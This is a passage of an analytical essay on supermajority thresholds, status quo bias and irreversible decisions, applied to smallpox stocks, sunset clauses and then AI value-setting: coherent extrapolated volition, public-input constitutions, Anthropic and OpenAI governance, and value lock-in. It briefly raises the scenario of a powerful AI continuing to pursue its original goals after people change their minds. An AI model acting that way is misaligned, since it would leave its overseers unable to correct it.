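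Another remedy is to let courts draw conclusions from what a legislature has already accepted. Suppose more than two thirds of its members agree on a goal, and more than two thirds agree that the goal requires a certain agency. More than one third must then agree with both, so fewer than two thirds can consistently oppose the agency. A court that approves the agency will therefore not contradict a two-thirds majority. The method suits only short arguments, because the required share rises to three quarters if the reasoning involves four propositions and seven eighths if it involves eight.

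Goodin and List argue that a group choosing a voting rule should first ask whether some minority needs a veto or the decision calls for unusual certainty. If so, it should ask whether one option deserves more protection than the other. An ordinary supermajority rule is right only if the answer to both questions is yes. Irreversibility can justify a yes to the second question only when one option is much harder to undo than the other.

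### Which minorities the rules protect

The political scientist McGann argues that supermajority rules protect only the minorities that like things as they are, though people often defend the rules as a protection for minorities in general. A group that suffers under the present law needs to change it, and a higher threshold makes that harder. In the United States Senate, for example, opponents of civil rights laws long relied on the rule that ending debate takes a supermajority.

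McGann also compares the worst result each person could be unable to overturn. In the flood-defence example, the person who wants to spend 1 million could be stuck with a budget of 51 million under simple majority, 67 million under a two-thirds rule and 100 million under unanimity. For the person who wants to spend 100 million, the worst cases are 50, 34 and 1 million. McGann proves that raising the threshold never improves anyone's worst case. People who did not know their place in the line and wanted to avoid the worst result should therefore choose simple majority.

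A higher threshold can also take away a small group's bargaining power. In another of McGann's examples, eight voters form groups of three, three and two. If a proposal needs five votes, any two groups can pass it, so the smallest group is as useful a partner as the others. If it needs six, the two larger groups can pass it together, but neither can pass it with only the smallest group's support, so the smallest group has no influence.

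The best reply is that the protection McGann describes depends on being able to overturn a decision later. A minority that loses an ordinary vote can break up the majority by offering its support to part of the winning side, but it cannot do this after an irreversible choice. This protection also doesn't help a minority whose votes nobody needs. Goodin and List think a veto may be justified for a cohesive group with strong, distinct interests.

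The reply only works for minorities that a permanent change would harm, and gives no reason to make change harder for a minority that the status quo harms. Requiring the consent of the group at risk, such as the people whose valley a dam would flood, protects them more precisely than a general two-thirds rule, which lets any third of the voters block the change for any reason.

The philosopher Gaus defended the status quo bias on different grounds. He argued that laws coerce people, and coercion needs a justification that everyone has reason to accept, so the rules should make it hard to pass laws. Ganghof (2012), in *Does Public Reason Require Supermajoritarian Democracy?*, answers that such rules can also block laws that would reduce coercion. If a parliament considers cutting a tax from 80% to 20%, a supermajority rule protects the higher tax. Laws coerce people only when officials enforce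 them, and officials enforce old laws as well as new ones. Someone who wants to limit coercion should therefore be as ready to let a minority repeal an old law as to let it block a new one.

### Biases that exist without a threshold

Ganghof adds that supermajority rules may be unnecessary because passing a law already takes time and effort, and people tend to prefer what they have. Uncertainty about who will gain can also defeat a reform under simple majority rule, as the economists Fernandez and Rodrik showed in 1991.

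Suppose 60 people would gain one unit each from a reform and 40 would lose one unit each. Forty of the gainers know they will gain. The other 60 people know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose a third of a unit on average. All 60 vote no, and the reform fails. If the government had introduced it anyway, 60 people would have voted to keep it.

Wrongly adopting a reform is less likely to be a lasting mistake than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose 40 people know that a second reform would harm them, while 35 of the other 60 would gain and 25 would lose, but none of the 60 knows which group they are in. Each of them expects to gain on average, so the reform passes. Once people know how it has affected them, 65 want to repeal it. A group that rejects a reform doesn't get the same chance to discover its mistake, because it never finds out who would have gained.

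If the second reform can't be repealed, this correction is impossible and its 65 losers are stuck with it. A two-thirds rule would have blocked that reform, which had only 60 votes, but it would also have blocked the first one, even if everyone had known their own interests. Promising to compensate the losers is a better remedy for the first reform, because its gains exceed its losses. A trial would also help, as long as the group can end it.

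The psychological bias affects how people judge the options themselves. In a 1989 experiment by the economist Knetsch, 56% of students offered a mug or a chocolate bar took the mug. Of the students who were given a mug first and could exchange it for chocolate, 89% kept the mug. Of those given chocolate first, only 10% exchanged it for a mug. Owning either item seems to have made people prefer it.

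In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity should explain why the present level is better than the levels on both sides of it. The cost of the change or the risk of unknown effects can be a good reason. If the person has no good reason, the preference probably comes from attachment to the status quo.

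Florida limits its reserve fund to 10% of revenue, and the state's voters need a 60% majority to raise or lower that limit. Someone who defends the threshold in both directions should explain what is special about 10%. They could argue that frequent changes make planning difficult, which would be a reason to protect any settled figure. Irreversibility would not justify the threshold, because a later vote can restore the old limit.

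The test also applies to secession if the two positions are swapped. Suppose someone wants a two-thirds majority for a region to leave a country. If the region were already independent, would they also want two thirds for it to join? They could consistently accept a simple majority for joining if the region could later leave by its own vote, because joining would then be easier to undo than leaving. If they demand two thirds in both directions, they need another reason, such as the disruption that either change would cause. The test separates a concern about permanent mistakes from a preference for whatever already exists, but it does not settle which threshold is right.

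This distinction also limits Ganghof's point about natural biases. People's reluctance to change makes them cautious about all reforms, including those they could easily undo, whereas a threshold can be limited to irreversible ones.

### When delay destroys an option

A failed proposal keeps the status quo in place, but the chance to act later may be lost. Suppose a disease is killing the last population of a frog. A conservation board can move the frogs into captivity now, at a cost of 3, and their survival is worth 10. The disease has a 50% chance of dying out by itself, and the board will know in a year. If the board waits and the disease persists, the board can still attempt a rescue, but so many frogs may have died that the attempt fails.

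| Chance that a later rescue works | Rescue now | Wait, then rescue if needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 8.5 |
| 70% | 7 | 7 |
| 40% | 7 | 5.5 |

If a later rescue is certain to work, waiting is better because the board may save the cost of 3. If the chance is only 40%, the board should act at once, because waiting gives 10 half the time and an average of only 1 (4 minus the cost of 3) the other half.

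In general, call the value of survival V, the cost of a rescue C, the chance that the disease dies out q and the chance that a later rescue works r. As long as a later rescue would still be worth attempting, the board should act now if

(1 − q)(1 − r)V > qC

The left side is the average loss that waiting may cause, and the right side is the average cost that it may save. With the 40% chance, the left side is 3 and the right side is 1.5.

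If 60 of 100 board members vote for a rescue under a two-thirds rule, the board waits and loses 1.5 on average. Waiting counts as the safe result under this rule because nothing has changed, even though the frogs may be extinct by the time the board votes again.

The earlier threshold formula can include this loss. In that formula, a change is worthwhile if the share of gainers is above (L + v)/(G + L), where G is the average gain, L the average loss and v the option value of waiting. If waiting also destroys an option worth w to each person, the best threshold is (L + v − w)/(G + L). With G and L both 1/2 and v at 0.2, the threshold is 70% if waiting destroys nothing, 50% if w is 0.2, and 40% if w is 0.3. When both options are equally hard to undo, irreversibility is no reason to depart from a simple majority. When inaction is harder to undo, the group should make it easier to act than to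 wait.

### The last smallpox virus

The longest-running international example of a postponed irreversible choice is whether to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed in 1980 that the disease no longer existed in nature. Laboratories then destroyed their remaining samples or sent them to two centres, one in the United States and one in Russia. Expert committees recommended destroying those stocks too, but WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, has put off the decision for decades.

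| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1990 | A committee recommended destruction by the end of 1993 |
| 1994 | The committee proposed June 1995, but WHO's board postponed the matter |
| 1996 | The Assembly recommended June 1999, subject to a further decision |
| 1999 | The Assembly kept the stocks temporarily for research |
| 2002 | It extended this without a new date |
| 2011 | It put off setting a date for another three years |
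| 2016 | It agreed to discuss destruction again in 2019 |
| 2024 | It endorsed keeping the stocks, with a review by 2029 |

The early dates come from WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999), which also reports a 1998 survey of member states. Of the 79 that replied, 74 favoured destroying the virus, one opposed it and four were undecided. The 74 were 94% of replies but only 39% of WHO's 191 members. In January 1999, five members of an expert committee favoured destroying the virus that year, two favoured destroying it later and two favoured keeping it.

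The World Health Assembly tried to reach a consensus on a date for destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks, so a few determined countries could keep them by refusing to agree. The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) called the extension "temporary", but Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011) points out that research could continue until it had met all its goals. In 2006, African states asked for a new deadline. The Assembly responded the next year by ordering a review for 2011, and then postponed the decision again, as CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011) reported.

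The stocks still exist. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* presents the 2024 decision as the current position. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list visits to the Russian laboratory in November 2025 and the American one in April and May 2026.

Waiting has brought some of the benefits that option value predicts. The United States approved the first smallpox drug in 2018. Most of WHO's advisers that year thought developing further drugs still required live virus, though most saw no such need for new vaccines. According to WHO, member states noted in 2024 that the research had also helped in outbreaks of mpox, a related disease. However, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) cites a 2010 review that concluded the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

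Keeping the virus also carries an irreversible risk, because a leak could start an epidemic among people who are no longer vaccinated. The decision to keep the stocks is therefore reversible only as long as no leak occurs. If, for illustration, the chance of a serious leak were one in 1,000 each year, the chance over forty years would be about 4%.

Technology has also made destroying the smallpox virus less final. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) explains that scientists could now recreate the virus from published information, and that a laboratory had already made the related horsepox virus. It also describes forgotten vials found in an American laboratory in 2014, six of which contained live smallpox virus. Destroying the official stocks would still remove two possible sources of an accident, so *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* goes too far in concluding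 that it would be pointless. But destruction also gives up less if scientists can remake the virus, so the new technology weakens the case for keeping the stocks as well as the case for destroying them.

WHO's rules forbid anyone to produce live smallpox virus from DNA. The reversal test can also be used to ask whether the Assembly would now lift that ban to create new stocks for research if the two centres had destroyed theirs in 1993. If it would not, supporters of keeping the virus should explain why storing it is different from making it. They could reasonably answer that making the virus would spread dangerous skills, while storing it does not, but that answer depends on comparing the two risks and not on the fact that the stocks already exist.

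### Who decides that a choice is irreversible

Smallpox also shows that a choice can become more or less reversible after a group has written its rules. Someone therefore has to decide which proposals need the higher threshold, and people who care about the result will also care about that decision.

Suppose 55 of 100 members of a council want to sell a public forest. Irreversible decisions need a two-thirds majority, and the members first vote on whether the sale is irreversible. If a simple majority decides that question, the 55 will call the sale reversible and then approve it. If 34 members can have any proposal declared irreversible, opponents will do this whenever they expect to lose a simple-majority vote, and the two-thirds rule will spread to ordinary decisions.

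Ganghof describes the same problem in a two-stage procedure for regulation. Legislators would first vote on whether a practice, such as banks holding too little capital, was harmful, and then on whether to regulate it. Those who feared strict regulation would have a reason to deny the harm even if they could see it.

Constitutions often avoid the first vote by using a fixed list of subjects. But a list can go out of date, and it may cover many decisions that are easy to undo, as Florida's rule does. Another method is to let a neutral officer classify decisions. In Britain, the Speaker of the House of Commons certifies which bills concern only taxes and spending, and no court may question the certificate. The House of Lords can delay those bills for at most one month.

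These rules give less protection when a majority can overrule the officer who decides when they apply. The United States Senate used to require 60 votes to end debate on a president's nominees. In November 2013, the majority voted 52 to 48 to interpret the rule, without changing its text, as requiring only a simple majority for most nominees.

The most promising arrangement is for a court or an independent panel to classify a proposal as reversible or irreversible before anyone knows how the vote will go. It could use published criteria, such as the cost of undoing the choice and whether doing so would need another party's consent. Doubtful cases could get a waiting period instead of a higher threshold, because a mistake would then delay a good proposal but not let a minority block it. If delay could destroy an option, the court or panel would have to consider that too.

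### Relabelling and splitting

Even when the criteria are clear, proposers have a reason to describe a change as something the rule doesn't cover. After the Senate rejected the treaty to annex Texas, supporters in Congress passed the annexation as a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each chamber. In California, state tax increases have needed two thirds of both legislative chambers since 1978. In 1991 lawmakers imposed a charge by simple majority on companies whose products had contributed to lead pollution, and called it a fee. The state's highest court agreed in 1997 that it was one. Voters responded in 2010 by approving a broader definition of a tax.

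A proposer can also split one large change into small ones. If a rule requires a two-thirds vote for any project that clears more than 100 hectares of forest, a company that wants 400 hectares can avoid the vote by asking for 80 hectares five times. In a similar case in 1999, the European Union's highest court ruled against Ireland for exempting forestry and peat projects below a certain size from environmental assessment without considering their combined effects.

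Adding up the steps works when they are similar, as hectares are, but it is harder when each step makes the next more likely. A region might set up its own tax office, border service and currency by ordinary laws, each of which it could repeal. By the end, staying in the country might be harder than leaving. A panel would therefore have to judge where the steps were leading, and it could easily be wrong about what people intended.

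Sometimes people dispute what the status quo is. The United States Senate can pass certain budget bills by simple majority, but a provision that would increase the deficit after the period the bill covers, usually ten years, can need 60 votes. In 2001 a tax cut passed with 58 votes and was set to expire at the end of 2010. In 2025 the majority wanted to make expiring tax cuts from 2017 permanent. It counted them as existing policy, so that extending them appeared to add nothing to the deficit, and passed the bill by 51 votes to 50. If it had instead used the law as written, under which the cuts would end, the same extension would have had a large cost.

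### Sunset clauses and reapproval

The expiry date in the 2001 tax law is an example of a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a fixed date unless the group renews it. This reverses the advantage of the status quo, because supporters have to win again to keep the measure. The effect depends on the majority that renewal requires. If a law passes under a two-thirds rule with 70% support, and support later falls to 60%, the law will expire if renewal also requires two-thirds but survive if renewal requires only a simple majority.

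| Rule for keeping the law | Result if support falls to 60% | Result if support falls to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| It stays until two thirds vote to repeal it | Stays | Stays |
| It lapses unless a simple majority renews it | Stays | Lapses |
| It lapses unless two thirds renew it | Lapses | Lapses |

The last rule resembles a veto that Ganghof considers, under which a minority large enough to block a new law could also repeal an old one. It addresses Barry's complaint, because an existing law needs as much support as a new one. But it favours having no law at all, and Ganghof doubts it would be stable. Renewal by simple majority is usually the better compromise, since it keeps the original safeguard without letting a third of the voters preserve a law that most people now oppose.

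Canada uses renewal of this kind when a legislature overrides certain constitutional rights. The override lapses after five years unless the legislature passes it again. No legislature may sit for longer than five years, except in an emergency, so an election normally takes place before the override is renewed. Quebec renewed its override in 2024 for a law that bans some public employees from wearing religious symbols.

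Measures often survive their expiry dates, and a temporary measure can create the support that later makes it permanent. Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, the United States Congress passed a law that gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and the other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions. Congress also extended the 2001 tax cuts for two years and then, in January 2013, made them permanent for most taxpayers, with a Senate vote of 89 to 8. By then people had come to rely on the lower rates, and letting them expire would have felt like a tax increase.

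Renewal votes also give members repeated chances to bargain, as the European Union's six-monthly votes on frozen Russian assets did. Longer intervals between votes reduce this problem but leave mistakes in place for longer.

A sunset clause offers little protection if the measure does permanent damage before it expires, and it is dangerous if the expiry itself is irreversible. If WHO's rules had required the two centres to destroy the smallpox virus unless the Assembly voted to keep it, a single failed negotiation could have ended the research for good. For such choices, it is safer to require a review and continue the more reversible option in the meantime. The Assembly's 2029 review will work this way, although members can postpone the decision again if they do not agree.

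## What AI value-setting proposals and institutions already require

AI companies choose the values they train their systems to follow. So far these choices have been fairly easy to reverse, because a company can train its next model differently. Some researchers worry more about a later choice that could be permanent, since an AI far more capable than people might keep pursuing its original goals after people had changed their minds. Proposals for that situation contain detailed safeguards, but companies' current rules leave most decisions about values to a few people.

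### Acting only where wishes agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. The AI would predict such wishes for everyone and act only where those wishes cohere, meaning that they strongly agree.

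Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes weighing people's wishes rather than counting votes. A wish has less weight if the AI cannot predict it reliably, if it conflicts with the person's other wishes, or if the person today would struggle to understand it. A "minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity" might therefore lose to "a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%".

The rule also lets the AI prevent something with less agreement than it needs to steer people towards one specific outcome. Yudkowsky writes, "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." Suppose the AI estimates an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes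 that exist.

He gives no formula, but a made-up example can separate the effect of strong wishes from that of the asymmetry. Suppose 60% of people want an action with a strength of 1, and 10% oppose it more strongly. The weighted support and opposition are each group's share multiplied by its strength.

| Strength of the 10%'s opposition | Weighted support | Weighted opposition | Result if support must exceed opposition | Result if support must be at least twice opposition |
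|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20 | Act | Act |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | Act | Do not act |
| 7 | 60 | 70 | Do not act | Do not act |

The opponents win under either rule if the strength is 7, but at 4 they win only because of the asymmetry, which in this example amounts to requiring two thirds of the weighted vote. Malyshev's formula raised the threshold when losers had more at stake on average. An AI that measured the strength of every wish would already account for those stakes, so the asymmetry needs a separate justification. Yudkowsky argues that predictions about distant future wishes are unreliable, and that acting on a mistaken prediction is worse than holding back because of one.

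Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should leave people's options open where their future decisions are unpredictable. If their wishes are too confused for it to work out, it should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He sets no fixed threshold for agreement, but gives an example in which the AI is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on a proposition. He thinks that might be enough for the AI to write the rules that replace its own.

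The rule does not guarantee that minorities are safe. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80% of humanity united as one group, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still declined to write a list of protected rights into the design, because this would impose the programmers' views on everyone and because he expected at least three of any ten rights he listed to be wrong.

Yudkowsky began to doubt the asymmetry before he finished the essay, because if changing the AI's initial rules also took very broad agreement, humanity might never get rid of the programmers' mistakes. He decided that a strong enough majority should be able to rewrite the rules completely, without compromising with those who preferred the old ones. The asymmetry could stay in the initial design only if it did not create too much inertia. Constitutions usually make their basic rules harder to change, but Yudkowsky wanted the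 AI's basic rules to be easier to change than the rest, at least at the start, when only a few programmers had chosen them.

The essay also discusses a veto by a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Until somebody sets the AI irrevocably in motion, the programmers may stop it but not adjust what it decides.

A person who repeatedly vetoes outcomes can in effect choose among them. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts at the design, which he counts as 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits, and he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

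### A later version with more vetoes

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account to which Yudkowsky contributed, reserves this target for a project that is already very confident it can make an AI pursue complicated goals. It keeps the rule that the AI should do nothing where people's wishes do not agree. For example, if nearly everyone would want protection from a dangerous AI but people differ about pizza toppings, the AI should provide the protection and do nothing about the toppings.

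Arbital uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of a parliament to explain how a minority could win. Each group in the parliament has limited influence and can use more of it on the questions it cares about most. A small group strongly opposed to animal cruelty could then prevent it, because most other people would gain little from allowing it.

A parliament of this kind also needs a rule for what happens if bargaining fails. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen member would then decide everything. In a 2023 addition, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing out how dangerous this is. Suppose 1% of the members want to create a hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1 and this hell is worth −100, the other 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from a random choice, which is worse than no future. They would therefore accept almost any demand from the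 1% to avoid a random choice.

Under an ordinary unanimity rule, holdouts can only preserve the status quo. They have far more power when bargaining starts from a random choice, because they can threaten an outcome much worse than the status quo. Yudkowsky agreed that this flaw rules out a random choice as the starting point.

Arbital adds a second veto in case most people's considered wishes turn out to be cruel. The AI would first work out a plan from everyone's wishes. It would then predict whether the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, would accept that plan. They could not edit it. If they would reject it, the AI would prepare another plan, leaving out any wishes that would mean ignoring other people's welfare if given unchecked power. It would then predict whether the contributors would accept the new plan, and would shut down if they would not.

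The veto gives the builders a power that nobody else has, but Arbital argues that fairness does not oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. The limit of two plans also keeps the builders from using the veto to steer the outcome.

Any threshold requires someone to decide whom to count. The plan counts every living person equally and leaves out animals and the dead, though the living could choose to include them. A reader commenting on the article objects that others could argue just as well for counting future generations or for weighting people by their present influence. Equal weights would also take influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project might need.

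### The long reflection

Yudkowsky's AI would predict what people would conclude after more thought. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposed that people do the thinking themselves. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future is best before taking any major irreversible step. William MacAskill, another philosopher, describes a similar period in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

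The long reflection is a delay without a fixed end, unlike a constitutional waiting period, which ends on a certain date or after an election. Neither philosopher names a length, a voting threshold or a body that would declare the reflection complete. Ord thinks people need to be confident enough about the general direction before each irreversible step, but they don't have to settle every moral question first. His test is therefore closer to List's standard of certainty than to a share of the vote, although nobody has said how a whole civilisation would measure its confidence.

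Such a delay also needs protection from anyone who would rather not wait. People might have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a group from making its own values permanent, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. They would have to choose those institutions before they had learned much from the reflection.

The proposal gives little guidance for present decisions about AI, because it applies only after the greatest dangers have passed. AI companies already have to choose values for their models.

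### What public-input exercises required

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether members of the public could write a model's principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's statements.

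The exercise did not use a simple majority. Its software, Polis, sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. It then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = (a₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 2) × (a₂ + 1)/(n₂ + 2)

Here a is the number of people in a group who agreed with the statement, and n is the number in that group who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. In the following example, 98 people in each group vote on two statements.

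| Statement | Agree in group 1 | Agree in group 2 | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular in one group | 97 | 41 | 138 of 196 | 0.41 |
| Fairly popular in both | 69 | 69 | 138 of 196 | 0.49 |

Each statement has the support of 70% of voters, but the one with support in both groups scores higher. The score works somewhat like a double majority, and a small group affects it as much as a large one. In the real exercise, the groups disagreed about a statement that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and about one in favor of individual liberty, so neither qualified.

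The organisers chose the cut-off, merged similar statements and reworded them as principles. Participants did not vote on the finished text. Anthropic trained a research model on that text but was not obliged to use it in its products. The company later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge sample answers, and compared their judgements with its own rules. Where the two differed, OpenAI's staff drafted possible changes and decided which to adopt. In both exercises, public agreement made a principle more likely to be considered, but no level of agreement required the company to adopt it.

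### Who may revise an AI's written principles

Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026. The document takes precedence over the company's more specific guidelines for Claude, but Anthropic can revise it on its own and expects to do so as it learns more. The company asks Claude models for comments on the text but gives them no vote. The constitution does not require a public vote or notice period before a change. It also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as help create weapons capable of mass casualties. Those prohibitions apply only to the model, and Anthropic could rewrite them.

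The constitution therefore takes precedence over Anthropic's other instructions to Claude, but it is not entrenched. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy had a stricter procedure, which required the board of directors to approve changes after consulting an outside trust.

OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since. The company publishes dated versions, so outsiders can compare them. It invites comments, but it can change the text without advance notice or anyone's consent.

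Publishing a new version of a model's principles doesn't necessarily give people advance notice, because they may learn of the change only after it has taken effect.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

The outside body that Anthropic consulted is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five trustees, and the company has tried to ensure that they have no financial interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

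The Trust has little direct influence on Claude's values. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose most of the directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and staff decide how Claude behaves.

A body entitled to choose most of a board's directors can still lack a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), describes the company's board in early October. The Trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. Its directors therefore had only three of six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie.

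Other people can also change or remove the Trust's powers. The accounts below date from before and after the October filing.

| Change | Who has to agree | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the Trust with the trustees' consent | The trustees and the stockholders | 2023 |
| Amending it without their consent | A supermajority of stockholders | 2023 |
| Turning the Trust's special share into ordinary stock | The Trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock | Early October 2026 |
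| Overruling the Trust | The founders and the employees together | Late October 2026 |

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the stockholders' power under the 2023 rules as a failsafe against the trustees. It explains that the required supermajority grows over time because the company would gain experience with the Trust, and because a firm commitment would matter more as the company's technology became more powerful. A rising threshold suits an untested institution, since people can correct early mistakes easily and the protection increases with the stakes, but an error that nobody notices early becomes harder to fix.

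Outsiders could not check how high the threshold was for shareholders to override the Trust. As loops noted, any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public, because the company's charter did not provide it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees hold a separate class of stock that votes only on certain matters, presumably including whether to overrule the Trust. This resembles a double majority, since neither group can act alone. However, both groups are insiders, so the arrangement protects the Trust better from outside investors than from founders and employees who agree.

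Anthropic's seven founders can decide general shareholder matters without anyone else's support because, through a company, they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree how to use it, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. A deadlock among the founders therefore passes the decision to other shareholders instead of protecting the status quo.

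A higher threshold would give the other shareholders more influence. If a proposal needed two thirds of all votes, the founders, who hold 50.1%, would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the remaining votes. They could still block any proposal but could no longer pass one alone.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing still allows for the Trust's share to go away, to "preserve long-term flexibility". After the founders' share has gone, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. If one group comes up for election each year, anyone who gains the power to choose directors will need two elections to replace a majority, which adds a delay to the company's voting rule.

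### Control of OpenAI

OpenAI's history shows that a formal majority may not be enough to make a decision last. In November 2023, four of its six directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, which was enough under the company's rules. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. A two-thirds requirement would not have changed the vote, since four of six is exactly two thirds. The directors lacked the support of employees who could leave and investors who could withhold money.

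When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, a safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, which allows time to object but does not provide a veto. These terms cover the company's conduct and control, and do not require OpenAI to wait before it revises the *Model Spec*.

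### A 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model (one of its most capable) for research that makes AI more powerful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called it an experiment.

The 14-day wait begins after Anthropic has trained the model, so it delays development rather than a choice of values. It may still give staff time to notice unwanted behaviour before the model helps to build its successor. Nobody outside the company has to approve the model when the period ends, and Anthropic can shorten or abandon the wait. Blockchain time locks are harder to evade because software enforces them.

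### Thresholds, vetoes and delays

| Rule | Type | Whether it is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement under coherent extrapolated volition | Threshold with no fixed percentage | No, it is a proposal |
| Last Judge and contributors' vote | Veto | No, they are proposals |
| Long reflection | Delay with no fixed end | No, it is a proposal |
| Score in *Collective Constitutional AI* | Threshold that the organisers chose | No, the company could ignore the result |
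| Overruling Anthropic's Trust | Threshold | Yes, under the company's governing documents |
| Anthropic founders' 50.1% | Veto, and power to pass general proposals alone | Yes, while their special share exists |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Veto over releases | Yes, under the terms with Delaware |
| OpenAI's notice to the attorney general | Delay | Yes, under the same terms |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Delay | No, the company can end it |

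The binding rules determine who controls a company or whether it may release a model. The table omits Claude's constitution and the *Model Spec* because Anthropic and OpenAI can change them without a supermajority, an outsider's consent or a waiting period.

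## Whether AI value-setting should adopt such rules

Anthropic and OpenAI can revise their models' written principles whenever they choose. Requiring a supermajority for every revision would make errors harder to correct. The argument for stricter rules applies instead to decisions that would make an AI system's values impossible to change later.

### How long values could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make such a decision possible. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that an institution run by AGI could pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

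An institution would first need a record of its values that does not decay. Writing leaves too much out. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. The institution could instead store a complete AI mind that understood the values and consult it about new cases. It could also keep copies in many places and compare them to find any damage.

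The institution would also need staff who kept to those values. People have their own ambitions, and they age and die. AI systems could do the work instead, and the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original system for important decisions. If the institution already had uncontested military and economic power, it could also monitor potential rivals and rebuild after most disasters.

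The part about staff is the least certain. It assumes that developers can give AI systems exactly the values they intend, which nobody knew how to do when Finnveden and colleagues wrote. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every way an AI's values might drift. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it.

Even so, small yearly chances of a permanent outcome add up, as they do with repeated votes. A 1% chance each year amounts to about a 63% chance over a century.

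### What this does to the threshold

The longer a choice lasts, the more its later effects count. In Moldovanu and Rosar's example where every level of support is equally likely, the best threshold for a final choice is 76% with a discount factor of 0.9 and 97% with one of 0.999.

Much of the benefit of delaying a permanent choice of AI values is that people have time to improve their moral views. An AI that had permanently adopted the laws of most governments in 1700 would still be enforcing slavery. Ord and MacAskill want a long reflection before any such choice, and Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that humanity need not get everything right, but that "we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes".

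The 97% threshold is not a practical recommendation. The best threshold is lower when support changes more slowly, and moral opinions can last for decades. A worldwide vote would almost never reach 97%, so the rule would effectively ban permanent choices. Such a ban may be right, as long as people can keep revising the values that apply in the meantime.

Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Its values could still change, but the procedure for changing them would be permanent.

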